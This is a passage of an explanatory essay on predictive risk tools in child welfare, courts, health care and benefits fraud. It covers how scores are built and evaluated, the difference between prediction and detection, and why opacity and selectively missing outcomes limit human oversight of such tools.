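# Predictive AI and the limits of human oversight: opacity, amplification, and the line between prediction and detection

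## What is predictive AI, and how does a score become a decision?

Predictive AI is software that estimates the chance of a future event so that someone can act on the estimate. It may use an old statistical formula or machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Some judges consult such estimates when they set bail, and lenders, life insurers, hospitals, universities and child-welfare offices use similar ones. People also use the term more loosely to include detection, which is finding something that is already there, such as a disease or a fraud. Carnegie Council's *Predictive AI*, an introductory web page, lists diagnosing disease and detecting fraud among its examples.

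### One case, from old records to a decision

When a neighbour calls the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that two children next door look neglected, a call screener must decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the screener has had a computed risk score to consult. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain how they built the second version of the tool that computes it.

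The builders started with 82,211 past county records, each covering one child named in one report between April 2010 and July 2014. They could see what had happened to each child up to July 2016. To each record they attached 451 facts about the child, the family and the alleged abuser, drawn from the county's child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth files.

Next they had to pick a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Nobody has a complete record of child abuse, so the first version of the tool used two stand-ins: whether the child would be placed in out-of-home care within two years, and whether someone would report the child again after the office had dismissed the first report. The builders dropped repeat reports from the second version because families in custody disputes attract repeated calls about the same quarrel, and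 because black children were more over-represented among incoming reports than at any later stage. That left court-ordered removal from the home as the only target. Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nonetheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A child can be harmed without a court ordering removal, and a court can remove a child who has not been harmed.

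Some gap of this kind is nearly universal. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the stand-ins in eight deployed systems, five of which appear below.

| System and field | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts | What the institution decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, courts | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear | Release, or the amount of bail |
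| ImpactPro, health care | Medical risk | Health-care costs | A place in a high-risk care programme |
| Navigate, universities | Dropping out | Varies, e.g. enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer help |
| Upstart, lending | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | The loan and its rate |
| Velogica, life insurance | Insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | The policy and its price |

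To train the model, Vaithianathan and colleagues kept the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated, fitted the model on 32,224 of them and held back 13,577 to test it. Fitting means searching for the weights on the variables that bring the predictions closest to what happened. The team tried several machine-learning methods and chose LASSO, a form of regression that discards variables that add little. LASSO kept 126 of the 451 variables, and the finished model is a weighted sum of them.

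Much of what is called AI in the courts is less sophisticated than that. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal justice (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), concludes that most of the instruments in use around the world rest on older statistical techniques. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. The points appear to be regression weights that its makers rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, a commercial tool, also seems to be roughly linear. The review found only one working example of advanced machine learning in the field, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

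The Allegheny model converts each child's estimated chance of removal into a score from 1 to 20 (highest). Each score covers 5% of child records. A report gets the highest score of any child on it. If that score is above 17 and a child on the report is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "High-Risk Protocol" flag and investigation becomes the default. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records, but 24% of reports get the flag, presumably because a household with several children is more likely to include one who scores above 17. Another 4% of reports get a recommendation not to investigate. For the remaining 72%, the screener sees the score on a bar running from green to red, with no recommendation.

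A supervisor then reviews the high-risk flag and can override it, but has to give written reasons. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that, under the first version of the tool, staff went along with 61% of the flags that called for automatic investigation, so they often departed from the default. In the transcripts of caseworkers' discussions studied in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between, so mid-range scores may matter less than the tool's designers hoped. Finally, an investigator visits the family or does not, and the county records what follows.

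### What the performance figures mean

The figure usually reported for a model of this sort is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home had a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom no court removed. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The second Allegheny model reached 0.76 overall, 0.74 for black children and 0.77 for other children. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which the AUCs of six pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

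AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This is strictly detection, but the arithmetic is the same. The model's AUC was 0.91, and it would still be 0.91 if every probability were divided by 100, even though the model would then advise against advanced surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Among people whom a calibrated model scores at 10%, about 10% go on to have the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration. A judge who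 reads that a defendant has a 65% chance of re-arrest therefore often has no published evidence that about 65% of defendants with that score are re-arrested.

Once an institution sets a threshold, the model can make two kinds of error. A false positive flags someone who would not have had the outcome, and a false negative misses someone who does have it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is, which is not a statistical question. For the ovarian model, doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the chance of malignancy is above 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries would defend thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three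 for every two). The operation a woman with a 20% chance of malignancy gets therefore depends on which clinician sets the threshold.

The base rate, the share of the population in which the outcome occurs, also matters. Readers new to the subject tend to underrate it. For example, a model might score 100,000 people, 1% of whom will have the outcome, and flag 80% of those who will and 10% of those who won't.

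| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of 10,700 flags, 800 are right, or about 7.5%. The model is somewhat useful, since a flagged person is seven and a half times as likely as the average person to have the outcome, but more than nine flags in ten are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all people the model classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here, because the model gets 89.9% of people right and a rule of never flagging anyone would get 99%. Whether 7.5% is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. It may be fine if they receive a letter offering help, but it is hard to defend if they spend a night in jail.

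The general rule is short. Divide the flag rate among true cases by the flag rate among the others, here 80% by 10%, to get the likelihood ratio, 8. Then multiply the odds before the flag by that ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, which is the same 7.5%. If half the population had the outcome, 89% of the same model's flags would be correct.

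In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. Some of the studies had tested their models on samples in which nearly half the people were true cases, far above any real rate, which inflated the share of flags that were correct. Spittal and colleagues then applied a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled studies achieved, to real base rates. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, one flag in a thousand would be right. Among people just discharged from hospital after self-harm, 17% of flags would be right for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm. They concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

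### Three kinds of automation

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three types of automated decision making according to where the decision rule comes from.

Sometimes officials write the rule and software applies it. In much benefits software, the law fixes who qualifies and a program checks the applicant against it. Much can go wrong, including bugs and forms with no box for an important fact, but the software isn't predicting anything. Sometimes there is no written rule, and machine learning produces a model that imitates past human judgments. Automatic essay grading is the standard example. The model can reproduce the graders' prejudices, and it can also reach the same grades by a worse method, such as rewarding long words. Sometimes the institution chooses an outcome it cares about and uses data to determine which facts predict it and how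 much weight each one gets.

Wang and colleagues call this last approach predictive optimization when it uses machine learning to predict a future outcome and makes decisions about individuals based on those predictions. In their college-admissions example, a college that admits everyone above a test score is applying a rule. If it trains a model on its admissions officers' past choices, it is imitating their judgment. If it uses a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, it is using predictive optimization. They consider the practice illegitimate unless its developers can justify it, and they raise seven objections.

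The paper's definition excludes software that forecasts which neighbourhoods will see crime, because such software directs patrols and does not make decisions about a named person. The textbook chapter, which shares two authors with the paper, gives police patrols as an example of the same category, so the boundary is not firm even among the people who drew it. Predictive AI is the wider term and includes place-based forecasting and simple point scales that involve no machine learning.

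Predicting an outcome can also involve imitating human decisions. If the target variable is a human decision, a model that predicts it partly learns how the deciders behave. Allegheny's target is a court's decision to remove a child, and Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that a model like theirs may be predicting how the system responds instead of the underlying danger. They checked by linking the scores to hospital records. Children with high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later injury and 1.46 times the odds of an injury from abuse compared with other children, which supports the tool. As a control, they looked at cancer, which a child-welfare score should not predict, and found no clear link across all children. Among non-black children, though, the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high, and the confidence interval excluded equal odds. This result makes the hospital check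 less reassuring.

### Overseeing a case and overseeing a system

Human oversight can mean reviewing individual cases or reviewing the tool itself. In the first kind, a supervisor considers the family, the score and the allegation, and decides whether to depart from the default. In the second, reviewers ask whether the tool's target makes sense, how often it errs and for whom, and whether the office should use it at all. Allegheny County has had both. Besides letting supervisors override the default, it commissioned outside evaluations of how the tool was working and what effect it had, and an ethical review.

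Reviewing individual cases and checking the model itself catch different mistakes. A supervisor may know that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children, which no database records. But a supervisor reviewing one family at a time could not have noticed an error that the builders found in their first version's published AUC. The figure, between 0.77 and 0.78, was too high because siblings had been split between the training and test data, so the test was not fully independent. The European Union's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design, and that riskier uses call for more formal and fail-safe arrangements.

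Two problems make both jobs harder. The first is opacity, which means that the people who use, oversee or live under a system cannot learn how it reached an output or whether the output was right. Secrecy and complexity each explain part of this. The company that sells COMPAS, for example, publishes little about how it works, so outsiders have had to reconstruct its workings. But even with a nine-factor point scale that anyone can add up by hand, a judge still cannot tell whether a given defendant would have come back to court if released.

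The second problem is amplification, in which using a system enlarges an error or disparity already in its data. Suppose a model learns from arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. The police patrol where it predicts crime, see more offences there than they would have seen elsewhere, and make more arrests, which then enter the data for the next version of the model. According to the textbook chapter, even accurate forecasts might only increase recorded crime and arrests without preventing any crime. The two problems combine when an overseer checks the forecasts against the arrest records. The forecasts will match the records, partly because the police made more arrests in the places the model sent them.

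## How does predicting a person's future differ from detecting a present fact?

A crime forecast can help to produce the arrests that seem to confirm it, but a program that reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, can't give a woman cancer. She has it or she doesn't, and doctors can usually find out which. That is the main difference between detection and prediction. It comes in degrees, and four questions help to place a given system:

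- Does the fact exist when the model produces its output?
- Can a reviewer check the output before acting on it?
- How soon does anyone discover an error?
- Can the person concerned produce evidence against the output?

| | Mammogram reading | Sepsis warning | Re-offending score | Job-performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fact exist? | Yes | Sometimes: the patient may have sepsis already or may develop it | No | No |
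| Can a reviewer check first? | Yes, with a second reading, another scan or a biopsy | Partly, with an examination and blood tests | Only the inputs, such as the criminal record | Only the inputs, such as qualifications |
| How soon does an error appear? | A false alarm within weeks, a missed cancer perhaps years later | Within hours or days, unless treatment hides it | Up to years after release, and never if the person stays in jail | Months or years after hiring, and never if the employer rejects the person |
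| Is there counter-evidence? | Yes, a clear biopsy | Yes, test results | A corrected record, but no proof of future conduct | Past work, but no proof of future work |

Warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, falls between prediction and detection. Suppose a doctor gets a warning and prescribes antibiotics, and the patient stays well. Nobody can be sure whether the warning was false or the antibiotics worked.

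The job-performance score does worst, because people may not agree on what would make it correct. Wang and colleagues list some stand-ins for performance: sales for a sales representative, one-year retention for a flight attendant, and client ratings for a tutor. A salesman can close a lot of deals while being rude to customers and useless to his colleagues, so two managers who had watched him for a year could still disagree about whether his high score was correct.

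Even reading a mammogram involves some prediction. A biopsy can show that a small tumour is cancerous, but not whether it would ever have made the woman ill.

Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, treat diagnosis as a kind of prediction, since the doctor infers a hidden disease from test results. They are right that the statistics are the same for the ovarian-tumour model as for a forecast. They also point out that clinical experts, whose judgments often serve as the right answers in training data, disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, so detection has its own measurement problem. But a doctor with an uncertain result can order a biopsy to get more evidence about the same tumour, while a judge with an uncertain risk score can't order a test of what the defendant will do in the future.

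This is also why researchers can evaluate AI in breast screening fairly directly. A trial can send some women's images to radiologists with AI support and other women's images to radiologists without it, then compare the number of biopsy-confirmed cancers. Missed cancers take longer to count because a woman with a clear reading doesn't normally have a biopsy, so researchers follow both groups and count the cancers found before the next screening round. Researchers can't do a comparable follow-up for a re-offending score when judges jail the defendants, because jail prevents the outcome the score predicts.

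### How predictable are people's lives?

Nobody can check a score in advance, and how much this matters depends on how accurate predictions about people are. It would matter much less if models predicted re-offending as reliably as a biopsy identifies cancer.

The best-known attempt to find out is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 research contest that its organisers describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. The data came from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. Entrants had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver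 had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They saw the answers for half the families, built their models on those, and predicted the rest.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everybody. An R² of 0 means the model is no better than predicting the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, even 0.2 is a smaller improvement than it sounds. The typical error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.2), or about 0.89, so the best predictions of grades missed by only about 11% less than a guess of the average grade for every child.

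A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they tended to fail on the same families. For eviction, the big errors were on the families who faced it, the ones a housing office would want to find.

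A low R² doesn't prove that a model is useless, especially when the outcome is rare. The earlier model flags 80% of future cases and 10% of everyone else, at a base rate of 1%. Its AUC is 0.85, which most developers would be happy with. But if it gives each flagged person a 7.5% chance and everybody else a 0.2% chance, its R² is only about 0.05. So a model can be decent at ranking people while leaving nearly all the variation between them unexplained. The Challenge's comparison with the four-variable regression is therefore more informative than the low R². Thousands of extra variables and months of work by hundreds of researchers improved the predictions very little.

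Six outcomes is a small sample, and the organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The models did better mostly on outcomes that carry over from earlier years, such as whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

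The researchers also compared their best models with a regression on a single variable. For the median outcome, the best model's R² was 0.01 higher. Machine learning predicted height well, with an R² of 0.62, but a regression on two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, did equally well.

These figures come from a preprint that has so far used only half of its sample, and they don't apply directly to the tools that agencies use. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, whereas many social-service models predict weeks or months ahead, which ought to be easier. Agencies also tend to have records on more people, but they often know less about each one. Their models also have to work on next year's cases, which is harder than the preprint's test on families from the same cohort in the same year.

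The Netherlands, which has about as much data as any country, is a good place to test whether more data would solve the problem. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entrants used a survey sample of 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering all of the roughly six million residents in that age range.

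| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child whom the model found | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| F1 (the harmonic mean of the two shares) | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Part of the survey model's lead came from a higher base rate, 22% against 15%, but it was still no worse after the researchers adjusted for that. Its main advantage was a question about whether and when people intended to have a child, which no register contains. A model using only the answer to that question had an F1 of 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries failed to beat it. Asking people about their plans is easy and seems underrated, although a defendant who wants bail has a reason to give a reassuring answer.

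Adding more people to the register model's training data didn't help much either after about 100,000 records. A language model and another neural network, both designed to use whole life histories, scored 0.57, slightly below the older method that performed best.

Some of the remaining error is due to luck. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance determined who had a child, with chance covering conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even a model that knew the first three would have reached an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. Biological luck therefore limits prediction, but the best real model scored well below that limit. The rest of the gap could come from missing data, weak methods, or kinds of luck the simulation left out, and we can't separate these causes using the contest results.

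Different kinds of data might allow better predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays from a cohort born in Britain in 1958 predicted cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The result comes from one cohort, and an essay may reveal an ability its writer already has, which is closer to detection. Still, it is a reason not to treat an R² of 0.03 as a fixed limit.

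### Why more data only helps so much

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went to ask the families. They interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study and deliberately included many whose children had much better or worse grades than the winning model predicted. They use a standard piece of mathematics to sort the reasons. If X is everything the model knows about a person, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction, then

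average of (Y − f(X))² = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

The first term on the right is the irreducible error. It measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical, and no algorithm can reduce it without new information. The second term is the learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record. Better methods and more cases can reduce it.

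The interviews gave examples of irreducible error. Charles, who attended an online school, usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. Data collected when he was nine couldn't have included this change because it hadn't happened yet. Lola got 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a bad period at home, and her grandparents and an aunt had also helped the family. The researchers didn't ask about such people, though they could have.

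Asking about everything, including neighbours, would increase the learning error. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost no two people would have the same record. Asking fewer questions makes learning easier but leaves out the neighbour. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have improved the predictions much.

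Detection from any given image also has some error that can't be removed using that image alone, but a clinic can often reduce it by taking another image. For prediction, the most useful missing information may be about events that haven't happened yet. Weather forecasters have the same problem. Rosenthal and Sabuncu cite work that found forecasters would need sensors with ten times the resolution to extend their forecasts by three to five days.

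### How accurate are the tools in use?

Court tools do better than chance, usually by a moderate amount. Besides the AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools whose AUCs ran from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. Small studies seem to produce much of that spread, as the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. At an AUC of 0.7, a tool ranks a re-offender below a non-re-offender three times in ten. Most of these studies count new arrests or convictions, not new crimes.

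Wang and colleagues report AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue's software for assessing job applicants. The underlying paper says that anything above 0.60 suggests the model distinguishes between the groups "fairly well", but gives no evidence for that standard.

COMPAS is the most disputed of these tools. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a form with 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The output is a score from 1 to 10, and the company labels 8 and above "High". Dressel and Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted re-offending better than laypeople. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave only sex, age, current charge and the numbers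 of adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time about who would re-offend within two years, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since 48% of the defendants did re-offend, someone who said "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear model with two features performed about as well as COMPAS.

An overall accuracy of 65% doesn't show how the errors are distributed between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that black defendants who did not re-offend within two years were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be wrongly scored as higher risk. Wang and colleagues explain that a developer can't simply correct this, because a calibrated model can't give two groups with different base rates the same false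 positive rate unless it predicts perfectly. The conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates is therefore partly a consequence of limited accuracy.

Hospitals have had a similar experience with accuracy claims. In 2017, Epic, a large American health-care software company, released a sepsis prediction tool and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wang and colleagues report that outside researchers found an AUC of 0.63 in a 2021 study. After that study and several news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

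Sepsis is one of the easier outcomes to check because it develops in hospital within days and the records stay there. Even so, the 0.63 figure took four years to be published, presumably because no one was responsible for checking a supplier's model. The same check is slower and harder for a tool that predicts re-offending.

Accuracy can also fall when a tool moves to a new place. Wang and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some courts that use it, the true rate of violent re-offending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A threshold that suited the original data then leads judges to detain too many people.

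### Can models still beat the people they advise?

Even a mediocre prediction model could be an improvement, because a judge who sets bail has to make some prediction with or without one. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a strong version of this view from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*: "mechanical prediction is superior to people". The article disagrees for new or ill-defined problems, where past data are a poor guide, but accepts the point for well-defined, recurring decisions with plenty of data. Bail looks more like the second kind.

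Dressel and Farid's experiment, which seems to count against the claim, helped its participants by telling them after every answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then tested predictions of who would be arrested for a violent crime, as 11% of defendants were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it. People overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

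A rule that nobody will commit a violent crime also gets 89%, so rankings are a fairer comparison. In one dataset, Lin and colleagues gave people ten extra facts about each offender and no feedback. The half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of the offenders who later returned to prison, hardly better than picking half at random, while the half that an existing checklist ranked as riskiest contained 74%. The no-feedback condition is more realistic because judges rarely learn how their predictions turned out.

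A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, compared judges' real bail decisions with a model's risk predictions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They seemed to give the current charge too much weight, so they often released high-risk people with minor charges and jailed low-risk people with serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut either crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

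These numbers are impressive, but they come from simulations, and the jailed defendants had no outcomes to count. The researchers dealt with this partly by using courts' random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to try different assumptions.

Other studies are less favourable. Rambachan used the same data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether to replace all their decisions depended on how one values the different errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges and recommended cash bail too readily. The results therefore depend on the model and the judges. The model that did well in Kleinberg's study was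 a machine-learning system built for research, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is used in courts.

I don't think the two bodies of evidence conflict, because a model can predict better than a tired judge with a thick file and still be wrong about a large share of the people it scores.

### Detection systems that score suspicion

Some systems are called detection but do badly on the four questions. In November 2025, Sweden suspended a system that flagged benefit claims for possible fraud. The usual label, fraud detection, is partly fair, because a claim is already either fraudulent or honest when the system scores it, and an investigator can check by asking for pay records or a doctor's certificate.

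A fraud score typically measures how closely a claimant resembles people whom investigators caught in the past. Even if a claimant can prove that her child was ill on the day she said, she can't disprove a resemblance, and she may not know that anyone has noticed one. The investigation that checks a flag is also the action the flag triggers, so the institution acts before it knows whether the flag is right. An honest claimant may have to wait for her money during the investigation.

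The US Border Patrol's flagging of "suspicious" driving patterns is further from detection. Agents can check which route a car took, but not whether the route was suspicious, because an innocent explanation, such as a sick relative, doesn't make the route any less unusual. If they suspect the car contains drugs, a search will show whether it does, but the search is the intrusion that the flag is supposed to justify. A biopsy is also intrusive, but a radiologist can look at the image again first, and the patient can refuse the biopsy.

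A practical way to classify these hybrids is to ask what finding would show that a particular flag was wrong. A clear biopsy would do this for a mammogram. Documents showing that the claim was true would do it for a fraud flag, provided that the agency treats the flag as an assertion of fraud and drops it when the documents arrive. If a route is flagged as suspicious, there may be no finding that could show the flag was wrong.

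Passing the four questions doesn't make a system safe, either. Police have wrongly arrested people after face-recognition software matched them to a picture of a suspect. This is detection in the strict sense, since the person arrested either is or isn't the person in the picture. But a large search makes wrong matches likely. Suppose the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000. A search through a million faces will produce about ten wrong matches and at most one right one, assuming one photograph per person. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong, and the closest may still look a lot like him.

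Officers can check a match before an arrest by finding out where the man was at the time, or by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on his face. Showing his photograph to a witness is a weaker check than it seems, because the software picked him for looking like the suspect. When officers skip the better checks, detection loses much of its advantage over prediction. A man arrested on a wrong match can still produce a timesheet showing he was somewhere else, but he may be held overnight or longer before anyone reads it.

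## Why can overseers not see whether a prediction is right?

Unlike a man arrested on a wrong face match, a defendant with a high re-offending score has nothing to disprove it with, and the judge has no way to check it either. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the standard account of why algorithms are hard to inspect, separates three causes: a company or a state keeps the method secret, the people looking at it lack the training to read it, or the model is so complex that even its builders can't follow how it gets from inputs to output. Disclosure, training and simpler models would help with these, but not with a further problem that affects predictions about people. The outcome that would show whether the score was right is often missing, and often the decision itself made it impossible to observe.

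### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a background report with a COMPAS chart attached, which showed high scores for pretrial, general and violent re-offending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge named them among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

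He appealed, partly because Northpointe, the company that then sold COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could see the 21 questions and answers on his report, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, and correct any mistakes. He could also use other information to argue that the score was inaccurate. For future cases, the court required a written warning that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it over-classifies minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

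This gave Loomis only a limited way to challenge his score. If his record listed 12 earlier arrests instead of 11, he could correct the error, but he could not show how much the extra arrest had added to it. To show that the score was wrong, he would have needed evidence of what he was going to do after his release. The judge was in much the same position, because nobody had disclosed the method to the court either (Harvard Law Review, 2017). It is hard to act on a warning that a score may be wrong without knowing whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

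Lack of training came up in the same case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited several studies of COMPAS but said it was "not in a position to evaluate" their reliability. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson quoted another judge's remark that most judges are generalists who increasingly face complexities they struggle to understand. She wanted to let Northpointe file a brief despite its obvious financial interest, but her colleagues refused.

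Complexity seems to have mattered least with COMPAS, because it is probably close to a weighted sum. A better example of a complex model is the one Kleinberg and colleagues built for their bail study, which uses many decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A patient reader can follow any single tree, but not how all the trees combine to produce a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this opacity may be one reason courts have rarely adopted such models.

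Even a judge who could recompute every score by hand would never learn whether the people she jailed would have re-offended.

### The missing outcomes

Take a court that handles 1,000 defendants. Its judges detain 300 and release 700, and 105 of the released re-offend, which is 15% of them. What would the rate have been if the judges had released everyone? If none of the 300 detained people would have re-offended, it would have been 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%. If all of them would have, it would have been 405 in 1,000, or 40.5%. The records fit both answers and everything in between:

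overall rate = 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × (unknown rate among the detained)

The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30 percent of defendants are in jail. Anywhere from 0 to 300 of the detained people would have stayed out of trouble if released, so the court cannot tell how many of its detentions were mistaken, or which ones. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, which would be the same for a court with a million defendants and the same proportions.

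Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome a model learns from. It affects the model as well as the court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes predicts something narrower than its users want to know. In the bail case, it learns how often people re-offend when a judge has already thought them safe enough to release.

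The damage is greatest for the people whom a tool flags. Suppose a risk tool had flagged 400 of the 1,000 defendants:

| | Detained | Released | Released and re-offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 550 | 45 |

Judges released 150 of the 400 people the tool flagged, and 60 of those released (40%) re-offended. The court cannot know how many of the other 250 would have re-offended, because they were in jail, so the true share for everyone flagged could be anywhere from 15% (60 of 400) to 77.5% (310 of 400). This range widens as judges follow the tool more closely, and if they detained everyone it flagged, the court would have no evidence about whether its flags were right.

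Overseers often see outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places whose courts use risk tools. Lenders see repayment only from the people they lend to. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem in child-maltreatment hotlines, where an outcome appears only if a screener lets the case through. Screeners had dismissed 44% of the cases in the records of the Allegheny model's builders, and those cases gave the model no information about which children a court would have removed.

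Even a randomised trial can leave some outcomes unobserved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment with judges who didn't. Judges in both groups chose between cash bail and release on a signature. When a judge demanded cash, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature.

### What researchers do about the gap

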